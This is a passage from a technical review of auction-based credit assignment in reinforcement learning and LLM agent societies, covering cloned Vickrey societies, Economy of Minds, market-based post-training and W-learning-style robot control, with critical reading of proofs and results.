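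Without clones, module 0 bids 0 in s₀ to stay out of the trap. The second-highest bid there is then 0, so whoever delivers s₀ is paid nothing. Module 0 therefore bids only its reward of 0.5 in s₁. Module 1 can stay in s₁ and sell the state back to itself for the second-highest bid, so without discounting it bids 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. It wins every time, and the society earns 0.3 per step even though both modules bid truthfully. With a clone of module 1, the top two bids in s₀ would come from module 1 and its clone, and the price would reflect what that state is worth. In the experiment, the society with clones learned a better policy.

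### Choosing skills and transforming images

A module's transformation can be an option, meaning a behaviour that runs for many steps. In the Two Rooms test, all three modules were options. One opened a red door, one went to a green square and one went to a blue square. Chang and colleagues had trained these options beforehand and kept them fixed, so the society only had to learn when to use each one. At first only the green square brought a reward, and then they switched the reward to the blue one.

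Chang and colleagues compared the society with a monolithic learner, a single PPO policy that chose among the same three options. The society needed fewer samples for the first task and adapted much faster after the switch. A second monolithic learner, which had to choose individual moves, never solved the first task. More of the network weights changed, and by larger amounts, in the monolithic learner than in the society. The researchers took this as a hint that the monolithic learner's weights were more tightly coupled, but called the analysis suggestive rather than comprehensive. The results are averages over only three training runs.

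In another test, Chang and colleagues rotated each image of a handwritten digit by 60 degrees in either direction, then shifted it left, right, up or down. Six modules, plus their clones, could each apply one of these rotations or shifts. The society received 1 if a fixed classifier could then read the digit correctly, and 0 otherwise. It averaged 0.933. There were 480,000 possible inputs (the paper prints 240,000, apparently a slip in multiplying 60,000 by 8) but only eight distortions to undo, so the test is better evidence about learning to bid from images than about learning long chains of trades.

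### Is the auction responsible for the faster transfer?

A year later, the group tested the transfer result more carefully in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). They used tiny tasks with two or three decisions and a reward only at the end. After training, they altered the task so that one decision had to change and the rest could stay the same. They compared the cloned society with ordinary PPO and with a version of PPO with a separate network for each action.

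The society adapted faster in all nine transfer tasks, over ten training runs each, although the three methods had learned the original tasks at similar speeds. The gap was largest when the last of three decisions had to change, with the society 13.9 times as efficient as PPO. Even the PPO version with separate networks seemed to unlearn its first two decisions, which were still correct, and then relearn them. In PPO, the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so changing one affects the others. The error at the last step also influences the updates for earlier steps. A module in the society learns only from the prices just before and just after its own move.

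Separate networks are enough to explain at least one of the results. In another test, the learners mastered one task, moved on to a second and then returned to the first. When they returned, the society was more than ten times as efficient as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did as well as the society.

There is also a comparison missing. With clones, the winner pays its own bid, and its profit becomes

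r + γ max b(s′) − b(s)

which is the term in square brackets in the Q-learning update, with bids in place of Q-values. Chang and colleagues say that Q-learning with a separate network for each action would keep decisions independent in the same way and would be easy to build. However, they tested only the society and the two forms of PPO. The experiments support giving each decision its own learner and its own feedback, but they don't show that this takes an auction.

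### Learning may stop short of the equilibrium

The theorems all describe bids that are already right, and results from simpler auctions give some reason to doubt that separate learners will find them. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) let two learning programs with fixed valuations of 1 and 0.5 compete in repeated second-price auctions. The program with the higher valuation soon won every time. After that, the other program got nothing whatever it bid, so it had no reason to raise its bids to 0.5, and the average price settled at about 0.27.

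The result depends on the same bidder having the highest valuation in every round. Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, proved that a broad class of learners comes to bid truthfully, with high probability, if valuations change at random every round and all bidders first explore for long enough. Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, showed that adding randomness to the auction itself can also restore truthful bidding when valuations stay fixed.

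In a society of modules, the best module for a given state will often stay the best, so the same problem could arise. A clone that shares the winner's network helps, because the runner-up then learns from every win. The random absences in Market Bandit probably helped too, since they gave weaker modules a chance to win. None of these proofs covers a market in which valuations depend on what later bidders are still learning. Chang and colleagues described the learning dynamics of such societies as an open problem.

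### Rivals in place of clones

Cloning takes little extra computation when the clones share weights, because each module draws two bids, while using separate networks roughly doubles the number of learners. Either way, a perfect clone leaves the winner with an expected profit of zero, since the winner pays exactly what the state is worth to it. This is harmless within one computer program, but it matters if different companies own the modules, because no company would gain by joining or want to copy its own product.

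*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without exact clones. In its simplest experiment, artificial translators, each with its own costs, passed a document from language to language, and the finished job paid $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02.

With only one translator per link, all three payment rules failed. Under the plain second-price rule, the lone buyer paid nothing and the platform had to fund the seller's income, which cost it $0.88 in one case. The credit-conserving rule needed no subsidy, but the seller received nothing. In a first-price auction, the lone buyer learned to bid almost nothing, so the seller received almost nothing. Under the last two rules, earlier translators could no longer cover their costs and went bankrupt. That left fewer buyers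 for the translators before them, and the bankruptcies spread back to the start of the chain.

Gemp and colleagues then put several translators on each link, with costs up to 50% above or below the link's base cost. With this change, the market found the cheapest route and translators could make a profit. Two rivals per link were enough for two of the four first-price bidding methods, and four were enough for all of them. For their later experiments, Gemp and colleagues returned to the bucket brigade's first-price rule, with agents that learn how far below their valuation to bid. These agents don't bid truthfully, but they need no clones or subsidies.

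This goes against the recent trend. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues note in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) that most work on markets of AI agents has favoured second-price and VCG-type rules. According to Gemp and colleagues' summary of the paper, they find that first-price markets also achieve good overall results when competition is strong enough.

The method also worked with language models. In one test, agents with access to different document collections bid to add evidence to an answer, and a sales agent bid to write it up. The market answered 73.4% of questions correctly. A single agent using the same small model managed 48.4%, and one using a larger model managed 78.8% at about ten times the market's cost. But when the agents learned to bid with PPO instead, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments, the market scored only 40%. As competition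 drove profits down, PPO compared each profit with the higher average from earlier rounds, so even successful high bids counted as worse than average and the agents learned to bid too low. The market wasn't fully decentralised, because a central language model scored each agent's likely usefulness before the bidding began.

### Trading many goods at once

In all these systems, only one module acts at a time. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls this a deep market, because a single good, the whole state, passes through a long line of owners. The paper proposes a wide market, which divides the state into several goods, such as quantities of iron ore and iron. Agents buy some of each good, and each agent can transform only what it owns. The state of the world is the sum of everyone's holdings.

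At each step, every agent reports how much it would pay for different bundles of goods. The market then calculates a price for each good and allocates the full supply so that every agent gets the bundle it likes best at those prices. Buyers pay, sellers collect, and all the agents transform their goods at the same time.

This lets many agents act at once and also makes valuation easier. A module in Chang and colleagues' society must estimate what the entire next state will sell for, whereas a smelter in a wide market needs to know only about ore and iron. If two tonnes of ore make one tonne of iron, and iron sells for 100, the smelter can offer up to 50 per tonne of ore, ignoring other costs. This calculation, passed back through a network of producers, has the same form as backpropagation, the method that computes how each weight in a neural network should change.

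Finding the prices is much harder than picking the highest bid, because some goods are worth more together, like a clear doorway and a clear path beyond it, and others can replace each other. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that computing suitable prices is often intractable, and they assume a procedure that does it. Ownership is also a problem because agents may see only part of the state, and it isn't obvious how to divide the hidden part among them.

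The proposal also requires that an agent's action leave other agents' goods untouched. For two robots in a warehouse, a designer would have to make everything they could compete for, including the doorway and perhaps every patch of floor, a good that only one of them can own. If the designer missed one, the robots could still get in each other's way without either paying for it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report no experiments, and they leave open how to express standard reinforcement learning problems in this form and whether the market would converge.

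## Language-model agents that bid for turns: Economy of Minds and market-based post-training

Two linked projects from 2026 used language models as agents in the older design, where agents buy one turn at a time, rather than in a wide market. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and used a market to select its instructions. A few months later, a team with several of the same members also trained the models themselves. In neither project does an agent learn to bid for its own profit, so the results are better evidence about coordination and credit assignment than about honesty among selfish agents.

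### An agent made of two prompts

All the agents in Economy of Minds run on the same language model, and its weights never change. The agents differ in their two prompts, their fixed bids and their wealth. The model uses an agent's first prompt, the trigger, to decide from the current state of the task whether that agent should compete for the turn. If the agent wins, the model follows the second prompt, the agent's policy, to act.

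At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose trigger returned yes wins the turn, and ties are broken at random. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade algorithm, and then acts. The first winner pays the house, and the last winner collects the reward for the finished task.

Every agent pays rent at regular intervals, so an agent that never wins eventually goes broke. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds new ones, either by slightly altering a copy of the richest agent's prompts, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by amending a failed agent's prompts to correct what went wrong, which they call exploration.

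One of their teams edited a program that routes data between cloud regions. The team included an Evaluator, whose job was to call the scoring tool. Its first prompt activated it whenever there was new code. After the team had wasted calls on edits that left the score unchanged, a new version of the prompt required the Evaluator to run quick checks first and call the tool only if they showed a real chance of improvement.

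Two of the money rules differ from those of the Hayek machine. If a task bankrupts an agent, the system deletes that agent, restores the others' wealth to what it was before the task, and reruns the task, so the survivors can't keep what a reckless bidder overpaid them. New agents can also start with some money, which the published procedure doesn't take from any other agent. Such free money ruined cooperation in the Hayek machine, but Qi and colleagues report no collapse. Rent may help by taking money out again, and a language model can do some useful work even with poor prompts.

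### Outbidding everyone once

Since no agent ever changes its bid, a lot depends on how the system sets it. When a new agent first wants a turn, the system looks at the other agents competing for that turn and sets

new bid = highest rival bid + ε

where ε is a small positive amount. The bid then stays at that level for good. The newcomer is certain to win its first contest, so the system tries out every new agent at least once.

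Suppose a certain kind of turn brings in 10 on average, counting both reward and the next winner's payment. The agent that currently wins these turns bids 6 and earns 4 on average. As it grows rich, the system makes altered copies of it. With ε at 0.5, the first copy enters with a bid of 6.5, takes over those turns and earns 3.5 from each. The next enters with a bid of 7, and so on. A copy that enters with a bid above 10 loses money on average, goes bankrupt, and leaves the turn to the next-highest bidder. The surviving bids climb towards 10, although no agent has learned anything about prices.

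Qi and colleagues prove a version of this. Let V\* be what a turn is worth to the best possible agent, and let β be the highest bid among agents that go on winning there forever. Then

V\* − ε_max ≤ β ≤ V\*

where ε_max is the largest possible ε. An agent that bids more than the turn is worth to it loses money on average, so with enough wins it is sure to go broke. If the top bid stays too low, a good newcomer can enter at a profit, and each such newcomer has some chance of never going bankrupt. With an endless supply of newcomers, one eventually stays.

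The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring with the same average payoff. But the payoff includes the next winner's bid, which changes whenever a newcomer enters further down the chain. The proof also assumes that, whenever the top bid is too low, rewriting prompts has some chance of producing a nearly ideal agent, and producing such an agent is the hard part of the problem. The theorem explains why prices in an established society should be roughly right, but it doesn't show that a society of weak agents will become a good one.

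Even correct prices are coarse, because an agent bids the same amount for easy and hard problems and can distinguish them only through its trigger. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving all agents the same constant bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's system. They report that the fixed entry rule worked best.

Gemp and colleagues object that these agents "are not economic actors", because an agent can't change how it takes part in order to earn more. This limitation prevents the bid shading they saw in their own markets, but groups of agents can still prosper at the others' expense. If two agents usually act one after the other, whatever the second overpays goes to the first, so the pair loses nothing. Qi and colleagues' proof that bankruptcy removes a colluding group assumes that every part of the group that might survive loses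 money to the outside. A group that breaks even can persist and may become a monopoly.

### Five tests and their best runs

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) deliberately limited their agents' abilities. In the mathematics test, a planner, an executor and a verifier could each write only a short passage, about 128 tokens (word fragments) on average. In the finance test, each agent could use only one tool. The project page names the five founders of the finance society: Edgar, which searches company filings; Tavily, which searches the web; ParseHTML; RetrieveInfo; and Answer. After training, the experimenters froze the whole society and switched off the payments, so during testing the auction only chose which agent acted.

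| Task | Society, mean | Society, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, self-improving unrestricted agents |
| Mapping a neural network onto a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1, one unrestricted agent |
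| Routing data between clouds (cost) | $673 | $657 | $930, one agent that evolves code |

The MATH result needs the most care. The society used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and trained on 100 problems, from easy to hard. It solved 15.9% of the test problems before training. After training, its best run reached the headline figure of 57.0%, but the mean was 43.9%, eight percentage points below the single agent's 51.9%. The single agent's figure is an officially reported score, which Qi and colleagues didn't measure again under their own conditions. Training clearly improved the society, but the claim that it overtook an unrestricted agent depends on using its best run. With a second small model, Gemma 2 9B, the society's reported score was 45.1%, against 44.3% for the single agent.

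The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so each question was worth five percentage points. In the main finance experiment, the society's accuracy rose from 45% to 60%, a gain of three correct answers. In science, the society's best run got four questions right, compared with one for the rival system's best run.

On the chip task, DOSA, a specialised search method without a language model, scored 80.2. A single language-model agent reduced this to 43.1, and the society reduced it by another 9%. The society did especially well on some of the network's hardest layers, where it repeatedly arrived at a layout that chip designers already knew to be effective, although nobody had given it that layout as a template.

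The cloud-routing result is the strongest of the five. The original program cost about $1,035 to run, and the society reduced this to an average of $673 over three attempts of 30 episodes each. OpenEvolve, a single agent that evolves code, reduced it to $930 after 300 iterations. A team without market selection reduced it to $999 in the best of 30 attempts.

It is still unclear whether the market is a good use of computing power, since every agent's trigger has to run at every step. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the societies had 10 to 17 agents. Qi and his collaborators still plan to compare such a society, at equal computing budgets, with a stronger model and with a single model that gets more computation per problem.

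### How much the auction adds

Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time in the finance test.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without amending failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the mean by 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20. Removing either source of new prompts lowered it much more, and without amended prompts the society finished well below its starting 45%. On this evidence, most of the improvement came from rewriting prompts, and the auction's contribution is uncertain. The two effects are not fully separate, because in the full system the auction's payments determine which agents grow rich enough to be copied.

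On MATH, the experimenters changed the amounts of money instead. Multiplying the rent by ten, cutting the reward to a fifth, or quadrupling it gave mean scores between 39.0% and 41.8%, a loss of two to five points. The mean was quite robust compared with the Hayek machine, which collapsed when its tax was too high. The best runs' scores fell more, from 57.0% to between 44% and 47%.

Another experiment added a generalist agent with access to all the finance tools, to see whether it would take over. The generalist multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the Edgar and Tavily families grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the prompts. The specialists' prompts had become precise about a few typical mistakes, such as taking a figure from the wrong fiscal year, while the generalist's prompt had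 accumulated cautious advice about everything. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on prompts from one experiment, and a more capable model might handle a long list of instructions better.

The prompts do show what the society learned. In the science experiment, descendants of one executor agent carried nine of the eleven successful training episodes. Over five generations, the lineage's instructions grew from four general points to eight specific checks, such as counting equations against unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. Qi and colleagues argue that this made separate verifiers less necessary and so shortened chains from ten turns to three or four. Their list of successes only partly supports this, because the earliest success, in episode 8, already took three turns, and one in episode 36 took ten.

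### A bid as a share of the income

Economy of Minds does not train its language model further, so the society can't acquire a skill that no prompt will bring out. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with market-based post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. Each agent is a model with its own weights, and it learns both how to act and how to bid. The system has no wealth, rent or bankruptcy.

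A bid is also no longer a sum of money. It is a fraction between 0 and 1, the share of its income that the agent will pass back to the agent that acted before it. The highest bidder acts. A random draw settles ties, and if everyone bids 0, nobody acts and the turn passes. At the end of the episode, the system works backward from the last turn and computes

v_t = r_t + b_{t+1} v_{t+1}

credit_t = (1 − b_t) v_t

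Here r_t is the reward from the environment at turn t, b_t is the winning bid, and v_t is the total the agent receives, which is r_t plus the share passed back from the next turn. The agent passes on a fraction b_t of v_t and keeps the rest as credit.

Suppose three agents act in turn with winning bids of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and the only reward is 10 at the end.

| Turn | Bid | Receives | Passes back | Keeps as credit |
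|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 (discarded) | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

Nobody acted before the first agent, so the system discards the 1.6 that this agent passes back. The credits and the discarded amount add up to 10.

Each agent then makes an action more likely if it earned more credit than the agent's own average, and less likely if it earned less. The bid adds noise to what the agent learns, because it changes the credit regardless of how good the action was. For the same income, an action that follows a bid of 0.2 earns four times the credit of one that follows a bid of 0.8.

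The bids also work like a discount factor that changes from turn to turn. If every winning bid is 0.8, a reward of 30 that arrives 20 turns later adds only about 0.35 to an agent's income. Under a constant discount factor of 0.95, which Xu and colleagues used for their single-model comparison, it would add 10.8. Long tasks therefore need rewards along the way. In the Minecraft test, the goal is an iron pickaxe, which earns an agent 30, but the agent earns 1 for mining a log, 8 for a wooden pickaxe and 20 for a stone one long before that.

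A further weakness of the formula is that it doesn't account for whether a step was needed, as one episode printed by Xu and colleagues shows. Three agents had to find out in which country the film *Legend of the Lost* was shot. The Searcher found the right page and the Opener opened it, and the text named a location near Tripoli, Libya. The Finder then won four turns in a row. It looked up "Libya", "Ghadames" and "Libya" again before giving the answer. Every winning bid was 0.8. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer, the formula gives the Opener 0.08, the three lookups 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16, and the final answer 0.20. Each agent compares its credit only with its own average, so the Opener doesn't lose out directly, but the superfluous last lookup still gets more credit than the first.

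### Replaying a contested turn

Xu and colleagues train the agents to bid by replaying a turn with a different agent and checking whether the group does better, rather than by using this credit.

They call a turn contested if the runner-up bid more than 0. Say the Logger won a turn in Minecraft with a bid of 0.8, the Smith had bid 0.4, and the group went on to earn 25. The system restores the game and all the agents to the moment before that turn. It asks the Logger for a new bid, up to three times, until one falls below 0.4. If none does, it drops the case. Otherwise the Smith acts, and the episode continues to its end. Suppose the group now earns 34. The Logger's low bid led to the better outcome, so training makes that reply more likely relative to the high one, by reducing

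−log [p(better reply) / (p(better reply) + p(worse reply))]

where p is the probability that the Logger's model gives to each reply. If the two outcomes are equal, the system ignores the pair. Every four rounds of training on actions are followed by one round on bids.

Each comparison uses one continuation per branch, so luck can decide a single case, and the method relies on many cases to average this out. The method also has trouble correcting an agent that wrongly stays out by bidding 0, because it trains only the winner's bid, and only when a rival has bid more than 0. Such an agent can become the runner-up only if randomness in its replies happens to produce a higher bid.

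The total used to choose between the two branches is the whole group's reward, so these agents are quite different from the selfish bidders in Chang and colleagues' society or Gemp and colleagues' markets. A selfish Logger keeps the fraction 1 − b of its income, so it would seek the lowest bid that still wins, and it would hold on to a turn that paid it well even if the Smith could use it better. Training here gives the Logger no reason to do either. The prompt describes each agent's bid as a promise to share income, but the bid training never rewards the agent for keeping more. The experiments therefore don't test whether this payment rule would make selfish agents honest, and if different companies owned the agents, their bids might be very different.

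The replay also needs an environment that experimenters can reset to an earlier state, such as a game, a simulator or a stored collection of web pages. They can't reset the world after a robot breaks a vase or an agent sends an email. Xu and colleagues describe the extension to irreversible real-world actions as an open problem.

### Three specialists against one model

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with three specialised agents. In Minecraft, the agents start with nothing and have 120 turns to obtain an iron pickaxe. In the navigation task, a simulated robot follows written directions through a house. In the third task, the agents answer questions by browsing a collection of web pages. The researchers compared the agents with a single model of the same kind, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same total computation, including that used for bids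 and replays. The average results on new worlds, routes and questions were as follows, with standard errors.

| Task | Agents | Single model | Market-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft (reward, at most 140) | Logger, Miner, Smith | 20.3 ± 4.1 | 41.5 ± 5.9 |
| Navigation (reward) | Turner, Mover, Stopper | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 1.23 ± 0.18 |
| Web research (correct answers) | Searcher, Opener, Finder | 9.0 ± 2.1% | 21.0 ± 4.1% |

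The agents did at least twice as well in every test, but neither method came close to mastering the tasks. A Minecraft reward of about 40 corresponds to making a wooden pickaxe and mining three blocks of cobblestone. In navigation, each metre of progress towards the goal earns 1 and a correct stop earns 2.5 more, so an average of 1.23 means that most routes failed.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Three models have three times as many weights as one. The experimenters had also divided up the work in advance, since the game rejects any instruction from the Smith that doesn't begin with "craft", "equip" or "smelt". Two further training runs in Minecraft help to separate the causes. Both kept the specialists and their initial training but changed the market. In one run, the agents took turns in a fixed order and learned from ordinary discounted reward, and they reached a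 reward of about 15. The other run kept the auction but computed credit with random numbers in place of the bids, and it reached about 31. The full method reached about 42.

Specialisation alone therefore doesn't explain the result. Most of the gain over fixed turns remained with random credit, which suggests that the auction helped mainly by choosing who acts. The learned bids may add the other 11 points because they carry useful information about each turn, or just because they send more of the reward back to earlier turns. Random numbers between 0 and 1 pass back half of the income on average, while the winning bids in the printed episodes are often 0.8. An auction with a constant discount factor would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues didn't run one.

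They also tested the trained agents with some of the training undone.

| Bidding | Actions | Minecraft reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 15.4 |
| Trained | Untrained | 21.5 |
| Untrained | Trained | 27.2 |
| Trained | Trained | 41.5 |

All the agents had first learned from demonstrations, so "untrained" here means before reinforcement learning. Trained bidding adds 6 points with untrained actions and 14 with trained ones, so it seems to matter more once the agents can use their turns well. With standard errors of 4 to 6 points, the size of the difference between these gains is uncertain.

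The agents' shares of turns also changed during training. At first, the Logger took about 80% of the turns at the end of an episode, when the group should have been mining and smelting. After training, the Logger took 45% of these turns, while the Miner's share had risen from 10% to 40% and the Smith's from 10% to 15%.

Other ways of choosing the next agent did worse with the same trained action policies. A fixed order scored 23.8. AgentNet, which routes work through changing connections between agents, scored 20.9, and Graph-of-Agents, which selects agents through a graph, scored 25.4. But the policies had been trained under the auction, which gave it an advantage. The comparison also didn't include a central dispatcher trained on the group's reward. The bids are trained on that same reward, so such a dispatcher would be the natural comparison, and without it we can't tell what the group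 gains by using bids to choose the next agent.

### From three agents to twelve

Market-trained agents also adapted faster to new goals than the single model did. Xu and colleagues trained the iron-pickaxe agents further to make torches or stone bricks. After the same amount of extra computation, the market-trained agents earned about 35 for torches and 38 for stone bricks, compared with 17 and 19 for the single model.

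To test larger groups, the experimenters made up to four copies of each trained agent, without further training. They counted a world as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With 12 agents instead of 3, the share of worlds in which the group made a wooden pickaxe rose from about 78% to 97%. For a stone pickaxe it rose from 69% to 94%, and for a furnace from 66% to 91%.

The copies add no new skills, so the improvement probably comes from the bidding. Each model's replies are partly random, so a single Smith may fail to bid when the group needs a crafting table, but four Smiths are unlikely to all fail at once. However, 12 models have to produce a bid before every turn. The experiment also didn't test whether 12 different agents could learn together, which would make each agent's surroundings much less stable. Xu and colleagues didn't train larger groups, and none of their models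 had more than 10 billion parameters.

Copies also help when agents drop out. When each agent was unavailable 90% of the time, the group of 12 earned about 33, compared with 19 for the group of 3. If absences are independent, at least one of four Smiths is present 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a lone Smith, so we would expect the larger group to have some advantage. The auction goes to the highest bidder among those present, so the agents did not have to reorganise themselves to get this advantage.

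## Competing objectives that bid for control of one robot

The bidders in the last three sections worked on one task with one final reward. Bids can also settle conflicts between different goals within a single machine. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) uses the example of a robot that carries food to cats in a shelter. Hungry cats appear at unpredictable times and places, and each request lapses if the robot takes too long. The robot can drive in only one direction at a time, so going to one cat may mean missing another's request.

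Shabadi and Mallik give each cat its own policy, which earns reward for that cat alone, rather than training a single policy on the summed rewards for all the cats. The policies bid at regular intervals, and the highest bidder steers the robot. When a request appears or lapses, the system adds or removes one policy and leaves the others unchanged.

### W-learning: the cost of not being obeyed

Humphrys, in *W-learning* (1995), had already put several selfish Q-learners inside one simulated robot. Each learner had its own reward function. At every step it suggested an action with a weight W, and the robot carried out the suggestion with the largest weight. Every learner that didn't get its way then corrected its weight for that state:

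W ← (1 − α) W + α (P − A)

Here P is the return the learner predicted for its own suggestion, and A is the reward it actually got plus the discounted value of the next state. W therefore estimates how much the learner loses when the current winner decides. The winner does not update its own weight. If it did, the weight would fall towards 0, because the winner normally gets what it predicted. The other learners would then overtake it, and control would keep switching between them.

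A learner may not need control even in a state where it has a lot at stake, because another learner's action may suit it. This happened in Humphrys's test, in which a robot on a small grid gathered food, brought it to a nest and avoided a predator. Once the robot was carrying food, the food learner could get no more reward until the robot dropped the food off, and only the nest learner could find the nest. The food learner's weight fell below 0 in those states, and the nest learner took over. Together they brought food home, although neither had that goal. A genetic algorithm chose the sizes of the rewards, and the resulting robots beat the best of four handwritten programs under four of five scoring rules.

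Humphrys sketched a proof that the competition in each state settles on one winner, but the winner can depend on which agent leads at the start. Suppose agent 1 loses 3 when agent 2 decides, agent 2 loses 9 when agent 3 decides, and there are no other losses. If agent 2 leads at the start, agent 1 overtakes it with a weight of 3 and stays in control. If agent 3 leads at the start, agent 2 overtakes it with a weight of 9 and stays in control.

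W-learning involves no payments. A fixed formula sets each learner's weight, so the learner cannot exaggerate it. Policies that choose their own bids can exaggerate, so a high bid must carry a penalty.

### The rules of the auction

In Shabadi and Mallik's auction, each policy proposes a move and a whole-number bid. The designer sets three quantities:

- The bidding interval τ is the number of steps for which the winner keeps control.
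- The bid limit β is the highest bid allowed.
- The bid penalty ρ is the reward a policy gives up per unit of its bid.

In the main cat-feeding test, τ was 5, β was 6 and ρ was 0.1, so a bid of 4 cost 0.4. A random draw settles ties. Only the winner pays for its bid under the Winner-Pays rule, while every policy pays for its own bid under the All-Pay rule.

These payments are deducted from reward during training, not transferred to another policy, and they teach the policies when a high bid is worthwhile. The bucket brigade needed payments between agents to pass a late reward back to earlier ones. Here, each policy receives the reward for its own cat regardless of which policy was steering at the time, so no such transfer is needed.

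Shabadi and Mallik call the resulting model a Markov bidding game, which is a Markov game with one player per goal. Its state records the state of the world, which policy is in control and how many steps remain until the next auction. Each player's reward is the reward for its own goal, minus ρ times its bid whenever the payment rule charges that player.

### Control gain

How much should a policy bid? That depends on its control gain, which for policy i is

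G_i = (value to i if i wins) − (value to i if another policy wins)

Both values are discounted future rewards for goal i, excluding the payment for the current bid. Suppose the robot stands at a junction with one cat on the left and another on the right. The left cat's policy estimates a value of 30 if the robot goes left for the next five steps and 22 if it goes right, so its control gain is 8. The right cat's policy estimates 26 if the robot goes right and 22 if it goes left, so its control gain is 4.

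Now a third cat sits down next to the one on the left. If the left-hand cat's policy is going to win anyway, the third cat's policy gains almost nothing by winning instead, since the robot will drive the same way. Control gain falls when goals coincide, even if both cats are very hungry. Humphrys's W measures nearly the same thing, but W-learning computes the number and uses it directly, while here each policy has to learn a bid that reflects its control gain.

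### Who wins in equilibrium

For Winner-Pays, Shabadi and Mallik prove that the policy with the largest control gain wins in a pure Nash equilibrium, where every policy settles on a definite bid. The theorem requires that the largest possible payment, ρβ, exceed every policy's gain and that the largest gain exceed the second largest by more than ρ.

With gains of 8 and 4, ρ = 1 and β = 10, the weaker policy would take a net loss if it won with a bid above 4. If it won with a bid of 4, the stronger policy could bid 5 for a net gain of 3, so the weaker policy can't outbid the stronger one in equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover ties, but a difference in gains of more than 2ρ, as in this example, rules those out too.

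Under All-Pay, definite bids are unstable. A policy that expects to lose would save money by bidding 0, the winner could then bid almost nothing, and the loser would have reason to bid again. In equilibrium the policies randomise. The All-Pay theorem assumes that bids can be any real number up to the limit. If i has the largest gain and j the second largest, i wins with probability

1 − G_j / (2G_i)

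With gains of 8 and 4, the stronger policy wins with probability 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. With ρ = 1 again, it draws its bid uniformly from the range 0 to 4. The weaker policy bids 0 half the time and otherwise draws from the same range, and any policies with smaller gains bid 0. The stronger policy wins whenever the weaker one bids 0 and half the time otherwise, for a total of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. It gains 0.75 × 8 = 6 on average, and subtracting its average bid of 2 leaves 4. The weaker policy gains 1 on average, and subtracting its average bid of 1 leaves 0. Neither can do better with a different bid. If the stronger policy's gain were 40, it would win 95% of the time.

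In a simplified setting with no randomness and fixed goals, Shabadi and Mallik connect the auction to a standard scheduling rule, least slack time first. The slack of a goal is the time left before its deadline minus the travel time. A cat with 12 steps left that sits 9 steps away has a slack of 3, so the robot can't spend the next five steps on something else and still reach it in time. If exactly one goal has a slack of at most τ, and the penalty for missing a goal is larger than the reward for reaching any goal, then that goal has the largest control gain and the auction favours it, as the scheduling rule would. The proof treats every goal with a slack above τ as safe, which is slightly too optimistic, because a robot that drives straight away from a goal for τ steps loses 2τ of slack, half from the time that passes and half from the added distance.

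The experiments don't seem to meet the conditions of the theorems. The largest payment in the cat-feeding test was 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, while feeding a cat earned 50 and missing one lost 50. When the next five steps determine whether a cat gets fed, the gain is far above 0.6. If two policies are in that position, the top bid can be worthwhile for both, and chance then decides between them. As with the cloned Vickrey society, the theorems also don't show that learning leads to the equilibrium bids. Shabadi and Mallik found that small policy updates and large batches of data were crucial for stable training.

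### Eight cats and two Atari games

In the main test, eight cats wander over a 30 × 30 grid, and each request expires after 200 steps. The score is the number of requests completed minus the number that expired. Shabadi and Mallik also split two Atari games, Assault and Air-Raid, into separate goals by giving each enemy ship its own policy, with at most three ships at once. They compared the auctions with single policies trained by PPO on the same number of environment steps, and with deep W-learning, a neural-network version of Humphrys's method. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024) had used deep W-learning to choose computer configurations that balance response time against cost, in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten random seeds.

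| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay | 72.5 ± 4.2 | 577 ± 43 | 3,870 ± 77 |
| Winner-Pays | 49.4 ± 4.2 | 556 ± 29 | 3,903 ± 90 |
| Best single policy | 51.8 ± 14.3 | 359 ± 26 | 3,549 ± 1,170 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 ± 2.4 | 311 ± 160 | 2,438 ± 626 |

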